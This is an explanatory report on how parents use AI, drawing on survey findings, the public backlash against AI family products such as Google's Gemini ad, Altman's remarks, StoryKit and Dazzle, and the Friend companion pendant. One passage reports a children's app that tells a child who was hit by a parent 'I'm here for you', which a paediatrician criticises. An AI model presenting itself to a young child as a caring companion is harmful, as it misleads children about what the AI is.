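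The remaining figure comes from *The AI-Enabled Mom* (2026), a report by BSM Media, an agency that helps brands sell to mothers. In its January 2026 survey of 500 American mothers, 66% had used AI tools "to find product ideas or parenting tips," including 26% who did so often. A mother who had only asked ChatGPT to recommend a stroller would count. The tools mothers named include TikTok's search and shopping suggestions from Pinterest or Amazon. BSM does not state how it found the mothers, though it runs a large network of mothers who promote products online. The figure is useful to brands, but it is very weak evidence about how many mothers use AI for parenting advice.

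### Approval by type of tool

Parents' approval falls as AI becomes more directly involved with the child. The first two rows below come from parents surveyed by YouGov. The third comes from *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026), a Common Sense Media report on a survey of parents with children aged eight or younger.

| Use of AI | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Parents asking AI for advice on parenting | 37% | 40% |
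| Parents letting their children use AI tools | 30% | 42% |
| An AI toy serving as a child's companion | 19% | 56% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. YouGov asked whether each practice is a good or a bad idea, while Robb and Mann asked what parents want for their own child. YouGov's sample also includes parents of teenagers, and a teenager has more use for a chatbot than a four-year-old does.

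Adults without children under 18 are more negative than parents, with 52% calling it a bad idea to ask AI for parenting advice. More fathers than mothers think asking for such advice is a good idea (42% to 32%) and expect AI to do parenting more good than harm (24% to 12%). YouGov's two surveys had about 1,100 respondents each, of whom perhaps 300 were parents, so any one of these gaps could be partly chance. But fathers were also more willing than mothers to let children use AI (37% to 24%).

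As with AI in general, parents use it for things they do not fully trust it with. Half of the parents YouGov surveyed had asked AI for health advice. In Lurie Children's survey, health was the most common use (53%), although 38% of parents were hesitant to rely on AI for it. Parents were most often hesitant about discipline (50%), and 37% were hesitant about emotional guidance. Most parents double-check AI's parenting advice before following it at least sometimes, with 50% always doing so and 41% sometimes.

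Some parents check AI advice with other parents. Peanut, a social app for mothers, noticed its users doing this and built a search tool that finds answers from its own members, according to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026). Peanut's president, Michelle Battersby, thinks mothers turn to AI more to manage uncertainty than to save time. Lurie's results weakly support this, with 23% of parents saying they use AI to make better decisions and 19% saying they use it to save time.

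Lurie found that 31% of parents have followed AI's advice over their own instincts, but did not report how the advice turned out. McCloskey takes the figure as a sign that AI could erode mothers' trust in themselves. That may be so, but instincts are sometimes wrong. A father who wants to give his ten-month-old honey for a cough, for example, should listen to a chatbot that warns him against it, because honey can give infants botulism.

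### Monitors and trackers

Monitoring tools range from cameras that check a baby's breathing to apps that track a teenager's phone. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Promise of AI in Childcare* treats this supervision as part of the work of childcare, which parents must now fit around two jobs. It also notes that the apps could affect children's independence and trust within the family.

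A camera monitor lets a parent watch the baby from the next room but leaves the comforting to the parent, while a smart bassinet does some of the comforting itself. Brookings' *Generation AI starts early* (2026) suggests that settling a baby can be a bonding experience, and that losing it might outweigh the bassinet's convenience, though nobody yet knows whether it does. A parent who has slept may also be more patient the next day, so the bassinet could help the relationship as easily as harm it.

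Couples can disagree about how much to record. Omi, a wearable device that listens continuously, has a feature called Parent Whisperer that records and summarises parents' conversations with their children. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a couple who are considering the device, with the father keen and the mother sceptical.

AI also gives parents more to monitor. McCloskey cites a survey by the research firm Count on Mothers in which 63% of mothers worried that AI would expose children to unsafe or inappropriate content, and 55% worried that children would confuse AI with people. Only 8% thought AI posed no risk. McCloskey says chatbots are harder to supervise than a video app because companies build them into search engines and other software that children already use.

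### Tools that talk to children

Robb and Mann have the best survey of tools that interact directly with children. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 parents for them, and its *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* describes the survey as nationally representative. The December 2025 questionnaire covered smart toys, robots and stuffed animals designed for children, and excluded general voice assistants such as Alexa.

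Forty-nine percent of parents had bought an AI toy or were considering one, and 43% neither owned one nor intended to. Only 12% of parents of children under five and 19% of parents of children aged five to eight owned one. Black parents (78%) and Hispanic parents (61%) were more likely than white parents (36%) to own or be considering one.

Among parents, 49% own or are considering an AI toy and 19% would like one as a companion, so at least 30% are open to the toy without wanting it as a companion. Many hope it will help their child learn or behave well. Common Sense Media's separate risk assessment of AI toys (2026) gives the share who want a companion as 22%, without explaining the difference, but both documents report that 56% do not want one.

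Among parents whose children already use AI toys every day, 48% are at least somewhat interested in AI companionship, compared with 12% of parents whose children do not use them. Familiarity may have made these parents more comfortable with the idea, or they may have bought the toys because they already liked it. If familiarity is the cause, opposition could weaken as the toys spread.

Parents mention other worries more often than losing human contact. In Robb and Mann's survey, the leading concern was the collection of personal information, at 83%. Lurie asked parents about their top concern with their children's use of AI, and 30% named a decline in critical thinking, 23% misinformation, and 17% the replacement of human interaction. Parents may object to an AI friend for several of these reasons at once, and the surveys do not separate them.

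British parents report more use and similar fears. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), from BSI, the national standards body, surveyed 1,000 parents. It counted educational devices as well as toys, which helps explain its high ownership figure. In the survey, 65% of parents were concerned that AI toys could replace real friendships or emotional connections, but over half would let a child use one unsupervised.

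Parents seem less worried about AI as a tutor. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reports a Common Sense poll of 1,578 parents of children aged eight or younger, in which 29% said their child had used AI for school-related learning. Of these parents, 23% thought it had mostly helped their child's understanding, 5% thought it had mostly hurt, and 55% saw no effect.

Some evidence suggests that a well-designed program can teach young children. Tiffany Munzer, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, described the research in Brookings' *AI in the Nursery* (2026). In these experiments, a character in a video asks a preschooler a question about what is happening. AI interprets the child's answer, but the character can only give one of a few prerecorded replies. Children learn more this way than from the same video without the questions. Munzer said that products like this are not yet on the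 market.

Apps on the market can say almost anything. Munzer and her colleagues told one what a child might say after being hit by their mother. It sensibly suggested telling a trusted adult, but added that the child could always talk to it too, saying "I'm here for you." Munzer objected to that phrase because an AI is not there for a child as a parent is, and a small child may not know the difference.

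At the same event, Andreana Castellanos presented Afinidata, a service for low-income families in Latin America designed to avoid this problem. Its chatbot sends parents simple activities through WhatsApp, based on the child's age and the materials they have at home. People write and review the content, and parents do the activities with their children.

### A mother's AI version of herself

Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist, spent much of the past year travelling for work. To stay close to her 15-year-old son, she built a chatbot modelled on herself and encouraged him to ask it for advice. Tech Times UK identifies it as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user can set up with instructions and documents. Baldeo uploaded screenshots of her text messages with her son and documents setting out her values and the family rules.

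Baldeo's son asked the chatbot, among other things, how to persuade her to let him go to a coffee shop in Chicago. Its answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences," and advised him on how to put his request. Landymore recounts Baldeo's interview with Business Insider, in which she said she felt "manipulated by my own reasoning." On reflection, she thought it was "a really clever way to use it."

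A written list of family rules would only have assisted the mother, because her son would still have had to call her about anything it didn't cover. The chatbot could answer those questions too, in something like her manner. Each time he took its advice instead of calling, it substituted for her, and she might never learn what was on his mind that day.

The coffee shop request is the part of the story that least resembles substitution, although Tech Times UK calls the experiment a failure because the boy outwitted his mother's copy. He used the chatbot to prepare for a conversation with his real mother, who still had to decide. Teenagers often get that kind of help from friends and siblings. It would be more concerning if he took ordinary questions to the chatbot and never to her, but the published accounts describe only this one exchange. Baldeo is also only one parent, and an unusually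 technical one, so her story shows how the change can happen but not how often it does.

### Does AI lighten the mental load?

The companies mainly argue that AI can relieve mothers of work they should never have had to do alone. In *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, Stanford University sociologist Cooper (2026) cites studies showing that couples divide planning and remembering even less equally than housework or childcare. Mothers who carry a disproportionate share have higher rates of depression, stress and burnout. Cooper also reports an estimate from the consulting firm PwC that AI help with unpaid household work could be worth $330 billion if 40% of people adopted it. This projection includes a value for lower stress as well as time saved, and it depends on the tools working as intended.

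Savings so far look modest. The parents Lurie surveyed said AI saves them an average of 58 minutes a week. An OpenAI executive quoted in Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* estimated that an average household does nearly 20 hours of domestic work, logistics and errands a week, so the savings would be about 5%. An hour still matters to a tired parent, and relief from worry might matter more.

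Cooper doubts that mothers will keep the time they save. She draws on Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, a 1983 history of household technology. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners made each task easier, but standards of cleanliness rose and housewives ended up with more to do. Bill Lennon, the head of Ollie, told Fast Company Middle East that families will adopt AI helpers as they adopted dishwashers, because the machine makes the job easier. Both can be right, since people may like an appliance that leaves them with as much work as before. A mother who no longer has to plan dinner might enjoy the free time or feel that she should spend it planning a better birthday party.

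Saving time also doesn't determine who does the remaining work. Rosaria Di Donna, the head of Familymind, argues that her app lets the whole family see what needs doing, so that one parent doesn't have to keep track of it all. Melissa Milkie, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, agrees that this could help but notes that a paper calendar can do some of it. If the mother chooses the app, connects the accounts and corrects its mistakes, she has another thing to manage. Axios also raises the possibility that AI will "let male partners off the hook." Fathers' greater enthusiasm for AI could help if it led them to take over running the app, but fathers who like AI won't necessarily do more of the planning.

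The parents under the most pressure may be the least likely to benefit from AI. Medill's *Research suggests less busy parents use AI more* describes a 2025 survey of 416 employed parents by Lan Nguyen Chaplin and Tom van Laer, who found that those with more free time used AI more. Chaplin attributes this to parents needing time and mental space to learn a tool before they trust it. AI might instead have given its users some of that free time, though savings of an hour a week would explain little of it.

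Parents also disagree about how AI affects their confidence. In Lurie's survey, 91% said it makes them more confident, while 16% felt guilty about using it and 33% thought other parents would judge them. Parents who feel more confident with AI can also come to depend on it. French, the mother in Texas, found AI overwhelming at first and now says that "the idea of not being able to use it scares me." Maayan Weiss, a working mother of two toddlers, told Axios that she sometimes avoids AI outside work to keep her thinking sharp.

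Another objection is that software replaces help from other people. McCloskey asked ChatGPT whether her sons should share a bedroom, a question she would once have asked her sisters and friends. It gave her a precise age range without clear evidence, and she did not hear about anyone else's children. Many parents still ask each other for advice. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Use Online Communities* (2025) found that about a third of parents go online for other parents' advice, and that most replies to distressed parents on one large forum were supportive.

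Critics also blame the shortage of public support. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher, told Axios that AI self-help may be useful but is another way of telling mothers that "help is not on the way." Partnership on AI likewise links mothers' interest in these apps to the lack of affordable childcare and paid family leave. But a parent with a feverish baby at three in the morning needs help right away and may have nobody else to ask. In Lurie's survey, 13% of parents gave AI's round-the-clock availability as their reason for using it.

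## Why did pitches for AI in family life provoke a backlash?

Between 2024 and 2026, five attempts to promote AI for family life met with anger or ridicule. Google ran an advertisement in which a father uses AI for his daughter's fan letter. OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended ChatGPT to parents twice, first for questions about a baby and later for a podcast on the drive to school. Meta tested an app that writes bedtime stories, and Marissa Mayer, a former head of Yahoo, described how her startup's assistant had summed up her daughter. Over the same period, apps that organise a family's calendar gained users with little protest.

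### Google's fan letter

Google aired the advertisement "Dear Sydney" during the 2024 Olympics to promote Gemini. In it, a father says his daughter wants to write to Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone, an American hurdler. He asks Gemini to help the girl tell the athlete how inspiring she is, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google pulls AI Olympics ad amid backlash*. The ad briefly shows the draft, then the girl running on a track and the words "A little help from Gemini."

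The father in Google's ad turns to AI because he "wants to get it just right," according to System1's *Google's Controversial AI Ad*. Critics did not think a child's letter had to be perfect. Shelly Palmer, a media professor at Syracuse University, wrote that the father was "teaching her to rely on AI for this critical human skill" when he should have guided her to use her own words (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The News International reported that some viewers made the same complaint and others feared a future in which human creativity withers.

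Google first replied that Gemini can give writers a starting point, and that AI can enhance human creativity but never replace it. The company then dropped the ad from its Olympics rotation a week after it first aired, according to Webster (2024) in *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*. Google added that the ad had "tested well before airing." The company had wanted "an authentic story celebrating Team USA," but Gizmodo's *Google Says AI Olympics Ad 'Tested Well' Before Inspiring Outrage* described the result as making AI look like a weak substitute for parenting.

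Parents have long helped children with letters by asking what they want to say or fixing their spelling. Gemini could have helped in the same way, by asking the girl what she admired about the hurdler and leaving the writing to her. A finished draft leaves her far less to do, even though the letter was supposed to come from her.

### Altman on *The Tonight Show*

In December 2025 the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon asked Altman whether he used ChatGPT in raising his ten-month-old son. Altman said that he did and felt "kind of bad about it" because he was asking a "genius level" intelligence why his child kept dropping pizza on the floor and laughing. He said he could not imagine working out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT, though people clearly "did it for a long time, no problem." According to Kral, the audience roared with laughter.

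Altman's main example was worrying that his son wasn't crawling at six months. ChatGPT told him this was fine, which was sound advice because many babies start later. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman talks parenthood on Fallon* collected reactions from a pop-culture forum on Reddit, where a popular post about the interview was titled "We're cooked as a society." One commenter told Altman to read a book. Another said that anyone who needs AI to raise a child probably shouldn't have one, and a third wrote that people "need human connection more than ever."

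Altman, however, had asked a factual question rather than handing over time with his son, and half the parents in YouGov's survey had also asked AI for health advice. He had said almost the same thing six months earlier on OpenAI's podcast, where he recalled using ChatGPT "constantly" in the first weeks and did not know how he would have coped without it. Freedman (2025), in *OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'*, reported those remarks alongside an education researcher's warnings about AI and children, but mentioned no outcry. The audience may explain the difference, since people who choose to listen to an AI company's podcast probably like AI more than the average late-night television viewer or celebrity forum reader.

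Tom's Guide reports no response from OpenAI, and Altman went on recommending ChatGPT to parents.

### Meta's StoryKit

Meta quietly released StoryKit in July 2026. Hall found the app in Apple's store in Mexico but not in the United States (*Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates 'personalized children's stories'*). A parent makes up or photographs a character, picks a setting such as an enchanted forest, and chooses a lesson such as kindness or courage. The app then writes and illustrates a story.

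It can deliver the story in four formats, which involve the parent to very different degrees. One is text on the phone for the parent to read aloud, so a person still tells the story and can stop to answer questions. Another is a PDF to print and keep. There is also a picture book with narration and music, and an audiobook that can play without an adult in the room, which Meta suggests for the car, the bath or the minutes before sleep.

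Journalists mostly responded to the last of these possibilities. Vivek (2026) wrote in the headline of *Suck at bedtime stories?* that Meta had an AI "to tuck kids in." Kral cites StoryKit's promise that users "don't need to write a single word" as an example of technology companies creating a market out of parents' difficulties. The backlash came more from mocking journalists than from parents, few of whom could have tried the app. Hall was kinder, calling it "a perfectly reasonable app" that would be well received if it came from almost anyone but Meta.

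According to Jha (2026), Meta designed StoryKit for adults and is studying feedback from the pilot before deciding whether to offer it more widely. Despite the criticism, the company has continued to release family products, launching Waddle World, an app in which children raise a digital pet, in October (Hutchinson, 2026).

### A podcast for the drive to school

On 31 July 2026, Altman posted on X about a "cool use case" he had heard the night before for ChatGPT Work, an agent (a program that carries out tasks over several steps). A parent would connect the family's calendars to it and explain the children's interests. Every morning it would make a podcast for the drive to school. The podcast might cover one child's soccer game that afternoon, another's upcoming birthday and some news.

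Alex Hirsch, who created the Disney cartoon *Gravity Falls*, replied, "What if you just talked to your children?" NextDraft's *Altman'd States* found that most responses were similar. Van Leuven's *Sam Altman says a 'cool use case' for ChatGPT is a daily* (2026) reports that by 3 August several sarcastic replies had far more likes than the original post. *奥特曼的ChatGPT育儿大法，捅了马蜂窝* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the like totals for both on 8 August.

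| Count on 8 August 2026 | Likes | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's post | about 11,000 | about 3,900 |
| Hirsch's reply | about 202,000 | about 17,000 |

Hirsch's post had about eighteen times as many likes as Altman's but only a little over four times as many reposts. Some people may have reposted Altman's to make fun of him. Users can keep liking a post while it is online, so counts from other days will differ.

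Other replies were blunter. One called replacing human connection "the worst possible use case" for AI, and another asked why Altman did not have ChatGPT read his post aloud to him before publishing it.

The fullest criticism came from Tsiao (2026), in *Should AI Be Making a Podcast for Your Kid's Commute?*, written for a media guide published by the Christian organisation Focus on the Family. Tsiao argued that the podcast would save parents no time. That conclusion holds because the drive takes just as long with a podcast as without one. Tsiao's own reason, that parents must already know their children's schedules and interests to enter them, is not quite right, since a connected calendar updates itself and interests need describing only now and then.

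Tsiao also wrote that talking with one's own children "shouldn't feel like another menial task," and worried about giving an AI company so much information about them. The argument that children who get used to chatbots may struggle to develop social skills applies only loosely to a podcast, because a podcast can't respond to the child.

Altman never suggested that parents should stop talking to their children. Families already listen to the radio or audiobooks in the car, and a minute of audio about the soccer game might get a sleepy ten-year-old talking about it. 凤凰网 allows that AI could help by suggesting topics or explaining the rules of the game. However, AI can't ask the child afterwards whether the game was fun and listen to the answer. A parent would usually find out by asking that the child is dreading the game after missing a penalty last week, while a program working from a calendar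 has only the start time.

The podcast idea was harder to defend because it would fill the drive to school, when parent and child are already together and the parent has little to do except drive. Sarah Baldeo's chatbot was at least meant for days when she was away from her son.

Neither Van Leuven nor 凤凰网 reports a reply from Altman. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI was already moving into this market and had advertised in July for a manager of family products. The commercial appeal is clear. Van Leuven quotes an estimate from Allison Stern, who invests in companies that sell to mothers, that American mothers control about $2.4 trillion of consumer spending a year.

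### Dazzle's three adjectives

Marissa Mayer's startup makes Dazzle, an AI assistant aimed at busy mothers. It analyses the photos on a user's phone to build a detailed profile, then suggests or performs tasks. In a *New York Times* profile of 25 October 2026, Mayer said that a teacher had asked her for three bullet points on what made her ten-year-old daughter special. She put the request to Dazzle, which described the girl as "empathetic, creative and an animal lover" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Marissa Mayer defends using her Dazzle AI to describe her daughter*).

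Commenters on social media called Marissa Mayer's story "bleak," according to The Week's *Marissa Mayer* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Former CEO faces backlash for admitting to using AI*, reported criticism from professionals on LinkedIn. Harpreet Kaur, who works at Microsoft, called the story "appalling and heartbreaking." Kaur did not think Mayer was a bad parent, but was troubled by where this kind of product was heading. Dylan Jones suspected that Mayer needed no help describing her daughter and had told the story to get attention for Dazzle.

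Mayer replied on X the next day with a fuller account. The school had emailed to ask for a slide for each of her identical twins' birthdays, and she pasted the email into an early prototype of Dazzle. She expected it to confuse the girls, but it told them apart. It also found photos of kindergarten projects she had forgotten, including a "snake denomizer" and a "sandcat playground," and related them to what her daughter is like now. Mayer added her own thoughts and showed the slide to her husband. When he asked how she had remembered it all, she told him about Dazzle.

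The *Times* had written that Mayer felt overwhelmed by the range of possible answers. On X she denied being overwhelmed by making a slide, and said that summing up a child in a few bullets was "laughably limiting." The next day she told Hinchliffe (2026), in *Marissa Mayer's AI backlash reveals a bigger question*, that she had been testing the product and "wasn't making a conscious decision to outsource." These accounts can all be true, since a person can find a question overwhelming and also be curious how a prototype would answer it.

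The example that reached the public, a description of a child as "empathetic, creative and an animal lover", was the weaker part of the story. That description would fit many ten-year-olds, and a parent who accepts it has let software make the judgement. Finding a forgotten snake project is closer to what a photo album does, and leaves the parent to decide what the project shows about the child. Mayer told Hinchliffe that describing one's child was not among Dazzle's suggested uses, but it was the use she had mentioned to a newspaper.

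### What the pitches have in common

Commentators repeatedly give three explanations for the backlash. People may object because the task is valuable only if a parent gives it attention, because the company treats family life as something to get through faster, or because the advice comes from a wealthy executive. The table lists the five cases alongside two others.

| Pitch or product | Takes over a relative's attention or words | Promises to save time or effort | Wealthy executive promotes it | Reaction |
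|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fan letter | Partly | No | No | Strong criticism |
| Altman on television | No | No | Yes | Criticism and mockery |
| StoryKit | In some formats | Yes | No | Mockery in the press |
| Altman's podcast | Yes, if it replaces talk | No | Yes | Widespread mockery |
| Dazzle | Yes | Only in Mayer's later defence | Yes | Strong criticism |
| Family calendar apps | No | Yes | No | Little protest |
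| Grandparents' AI storybooks | Partly | No | No | Mixed |

The time-saving argument explains the backlash least well. Altman did not mention saving time in his post, and the father in Google's ad wanted a better letter, not a quicker one. Mayer told Hinchliffe that she is trying to give parents time, but only after the criticism had begun. The products that do promise to save time, calendar apps such as Ollie and Cozi, are becoming more popular, according to Van Leuven. People may still have read the podcast post as an attempt to make parenting more efficient. In a TechCrunch column summarised by The Week, Amanda Silberling blames the industry's habit of optimising everything and objects that "our relationships with other people are not a tech product." She is criticising an attitude, which critics can detect even in a pitch that doesn't mention saving time.

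The messenger's wealth matters more. Altman and Mayer can pay for help that most parents cannot afford, and both stand to profit if parents take their advice. Tom's Guide suggests that when a billionaire can't imagine raising a child without AI, people fear being pushed to do the same. But the backlash does not depend on a rich messenger, since no executive appeared in Google's ad and Meta launched StoryKit quietly.

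Hall's remark that StoryKit would succeed if it came from almost anyone else can be checked against Storybook, a similar product Google launched in August 2025. Publishers Weekly (2025) describes concern in the book trade, which has its own sales to protect, and a harsh review by the technology journalist Joseph Foley. He found the stories "fairly flat and soulless," with characters who changed appearance between scenes, and thought the app missed the point of bedtime reading. So Meta's reputation is unlikely to be the whole problem. A small developer offers a comparable app on the App Store, *My Bedtime Story*, which lets users choose the characters, setting, plot and moral. But an app that few people notice can't provoke a backlash, so the absence of one would be little evidence that parents approve.

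Some grandparents now use AI to make storybooks about their grandchildren. These books are a better test because they are presents from a relative, with no company or executive in the exchange. Myle reports in *'Grandmaslop'* that they still get mixed reactions. Some objections are about authenticity, which fits the idea that people value the giver's own effort. Others are about children's privacy and whether the parents agreed, and those would arise with any website that stores photos of children.

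The remaining explanation, attention, accounts for most of the pattern. Calendar apps alone can't confirm this, because they have no famous promoter and also don't take over family conversation. Altman's post is more useful because the same person proposed both a calendar connection and a podcast, and Hirsch and those who agreed with him attacked the podcast. 凤凰网 concludes that people did not really mind AI organising the schedule, but minded it deciding what the family would talk about. A few companies that sell family AI make the same distinction. The cofounder of Hearth, a digital family calendar that costs more than $600, told Hinchliffe that mothers want AI to "handle logistics—and nothing more." The Fambot investor didn't want parents to hand over car chats, which is nearly what Altman's podcast involved.

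The objection to using AI in place of a parent does not explain the reaction to Altman's television interview. He had asked AI about crawling, which took nothing away from his son, and people mocked him anyway. Perhaps they heard a claim about "raising a newborn" and missed the modest example. Some also objected to needing AI at all.

These five cases are a biased sample, since each became news because people objected to it. A pitch with the same features that nobody minded would have attracted no articles, so it would be missing from the comparison.

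### What likes and replies can show

The 202,000 likes on Hirsch's reply are weaker evidence of public attitudes than even an opt-in poll. Even if each like came from a different American adult, they would represent less than 0.1% of the country's adults, but that small share matters less than how these people came to see the reply. They follow Hirsch, a friend shared it, or X's software displayed it, and such software tends to promote posts that are already popular. The count also includes people in other countries and leaves out everyone who disagreed or scrolled past.

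People may also have liked Hirsch's reply because it was short and funny, without holding a firm view on the subject. Some of those who laughed at Altman probably use ChatGPT themselves. Sensor Tower, a research firm cited by 凤凰网, estimates that ChatGPT reached about 24% of American parents with smartphones in the second quarter of 2026, shortly before the post, up from 16% a year earlier.

Of these cases, only the fan-letter ad was also tested on a broader audience. System1, an ad-testing company, rates ads from 1.0 to 5.9 stars based on the emotions viewers report. Ordinary viewers gave this one 4.4 stars, even though New York Magazine ran the headline "Everyone Hates That Google AI Olympic Commercial." System1's *Are These Supposed 'Worst Ads' Actually Creative Masterstrokes?* says that viewers connected with the father and daughter and with the story's emotional arc. Brand Innovators'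 *Innovator Insights* reports that, in the view of System1's Jon Evans, testing found "only a small amount of negativity" and Google may have withdrawn the ad too quickly.

System1 sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that online anger can mislead. Its star score would also mostly reflect whether viewers were moved by the father's love for his daughter, and a viewer can be moved by that and still think she should write her own letter. Palmer and others were judging what the father did, so both the score and their criticism could be accurate.

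The high score also did not carry over to later AI advertising. When System1 tested the Super Bowl ads in February 2026, the 18% with AI messages averaged 2.1 stars, while viewers' favourites were "heartfelt and human." Audiences may have grown tired of AI since 2024, or, equally, most of the 2026 ads with AI messages may have lacked a touching story. One good ad from 2024 is not a reliable baseline for an average from 2026.

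Replies are more useful than likes for learning why people object, because people give reasons in their own words. The same few reasons recur across all five cases: the parent should do this, the child will learn less, and someone is selling a substitute for closeness. But we can't tell from replies how common each reason is. Reporters also pick the sharpest examples, and Tom's Guide took most of its examples from a forum that it says "rarely pulls punches." Parents in YouGov's survey were almost evenly split on asking AI for advice, which was not apparent from the Reddit thread.

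An outcry has consequences for a company whether or not it is representative. Google dropped the ad even though it had tested well.

### How parents defend these tools

Some parents who use AI think the critics compare it with the wrong thing, since a parent who already looks for answers online is using the chatbot in place of a search engine. Altman has said he asks ChatGPT questions he would otherwise have asked a paediatrician at two in the morning. Amanda Caswell, a mother of three who uses ChatGPT heavily and wrote the Tom's Guide article, would have asked the paediatrician. But she points out that new parents already search their baby's symptoms online and read Reddit at night, and that what Altman did isn't dramatically different.

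Mayer argues that AI can give parents something they would not otherwise have had. She had forgotten the kindergarten projects, and her daughter's slide was better for including them. Critics might answer that her husband was impressed because he believed she had remembered them herself. Still, he then marvelled with her at what the software had found, and the memories were really from their daughter's life.

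Others defend the tools. Leslie Feinzaig, a startup investor, told Hinchliffe that family AI should take over the drudgery so that parents have time for work, rest and their children. Hinchliffe cautions that people disagree about what counts as drudgery. One father may love inventing stories, while another may come home from a late shift out of ideas and gladly read aloud a story that StoryKit generated, which is not obviously neglect.

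NextDraft's writer, a father, declined to judge anyone else's parenting, because his son was born at about the same time as the iPhone and "has never had my full attention." He thought the episode mainly showed how badly AI executives market their products. Parents who use AI may be less willing to speak up than he was. A third of those in Lurie's survey thought other parents would judge them for using it, and parents are unlikely to admit to it in a thread where thousands of people are mocking the idea.

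## What happened when AI was sold as a friend?

Google, OpenAI and Mayer's startup presented their products as help for parents. Other companies have sold AI as a friend to lonely adults and small children. Many people were angry, and since 2025 companies and lawmakers have restricted how AI companions can interact with minors. Most of these restrictions don't limit what adults can use.

### The Friend pendant

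The Friend pendant is a round white device worn around the neck, with a microphone that listens to the wearer and what happens nearby. It connects to a phone by Bluetooth, and Google's Gemini model writes comments that arrive as text messages (Roytburg, 2025, *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti*). The software also saves "memories" of what it hears. A wearer who has just had an awkward lunch with a colleague might get an unprompted message about it.

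The device began shipping in July 2025 at $129. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, then 22, wrote the advertising and launched it in the New York subway on 25 August, according to *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star. afaqs!'s *AI startup Friend's New York subway ad blitz met with vandalism, backlash* gives the date as 25 September, but that is when Schiffmann first posted about the campaign on X.

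In *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup's Million-Dollar Ad Campaign*, Dupré reports more than 11,000 ads in subway cars, 1,000 platform posters and 130 street panels. Schiffmann told Roytburg that he had paid $1 million for them, a large sum for a company that had raised about $7 million. He had already spent $1.8 million on the web address friend.com.

The posters were mostly white space with a line or two of black text. One read, "I'll never bail on our dinner plans." Others advertised a companion that would watch a whole television series with the reader, or never leave dirty dishes in the sink. Each slogan compares the pendant favorably with a person who is sometimes unreliable or untidy, even though the pendant can't come to dinner at all.

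Within days, riders were writing on the posters and tearing them down. Some pleaded with readers to "make a real friend." Others accused the company of surveillance, warned that AI would encourage suicide, or blamed AI for damaging the environment.

Schiffmann said he was delighted. He told Roytburg that he had left the white space on purpose and that "the audience completes the work." He told the *Times* that nobody vandalises an irrelevant ad. It is unclear how much of this he planned and how much he decided afterwards, though a founder who expected graffiti would have good reason to leave room for it. He also publicised a protest against himself. *The Friend AI pendant's creator publicized a 'Friend protest' in NYC* describes a flyer he posted online that invited New Yorkers with a grievance to "hash this out."

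In the *Times* interview, he described AI as a new kind of companion that would exist alongside human friends rather than replace them, much as a household can include a cat, a dog, a child and an adult. His slogans suggest otherwise, because they remind readers of times a human friend let them down.

### Who bought it

The campaign made Friend famous, but few people had bought the pendant by autumn. Schiffmann's figures for customers and users measure very different things.

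| Measure, autumn 2025 | Number | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pendants sold | about 3,000 | Anyone who had ordered one |
| Pendants shipped | about 1,000 | Anyone to whom Friend had sent one |
| Pendants activated | 434 | Owners who had sent at least one message |
| Website users | 200,000 | Apparently anyone who had started a chat |

The last two figures come from Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup 'Friend' Pivots to Website*. In October, Friend put a free chatbot on its website, and Schiffmann announced that it had attracted 200,000 users. When one person objected that typing "Hi" did not make him a user, Schiffmann replied that the person had created a friend and made a memory. Some of the 200,000 may have returned every day, but others probably visited to mock the chatbot.

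Sales had brought in roughly $348,000, about a third of what the subway ads cost. Friend has not published separate figures for orders before and after the campaign, so the total doesn't show whether the posters sold pendants. It also doesn't show that people refused the pendant on principle, since customers were still waiting for two-thirds of the orders, and the device lagged, forgot things and lost its connection when a *Fortune* reporter tried it.

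In early 2026 Schiffmann put posters in the Paris metro, and Parisians also tore them down or wrote on them, according to The Star's *Data fears and tech resentment greet AI wearable's Europe launch* (2026), an AFP report. Four months earlier he had told Roytburg that he was staying out of Europe to avoid its regulations. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, now wanted to know where Friend stored data and whether the data could train AI. By April the company had postponed its launch throughout the European Union to review whether it complied with privacy law, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Necklace Launch Suspended in EU Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

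On 30 July 2026 the company released Friend 2.0, which can reply aloud through a speaker. It costs $249, nearly double the old price. According to Popa (2026), in *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, the pendant keeps its memories of the owner for only 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month.

The company also pledged never to release an update meant to erase a friend's identity or fundamentally change "who they have become." Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, thinks the pledge comes close to claiming that the devices are conscious. The pledge may also appeal to users for a more practical reason, since people who grow attached to a chatbot can be upset when an update changes how it talks.

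Friend has released little sales information about the new model. The Gadgeteer (2026) still relied on the figures from autumn 2025 when it covered the relaunch. In one of the testimonials Schiffmann has posted, a woman who calls her pendant Vector has a seizure on camera. Wright reports that when she woke in hospital, she hoped Vector was okay. A company chooses its own testimonials, but this one suggests that at least one owner is strongly attached to the device.

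### Zuckerberg and the shortage of friends

In April 2025, a few months before the subway campaign, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known argument for AI friends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy. Zuckerberg answered that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "meaningfully more," perhaps 15.

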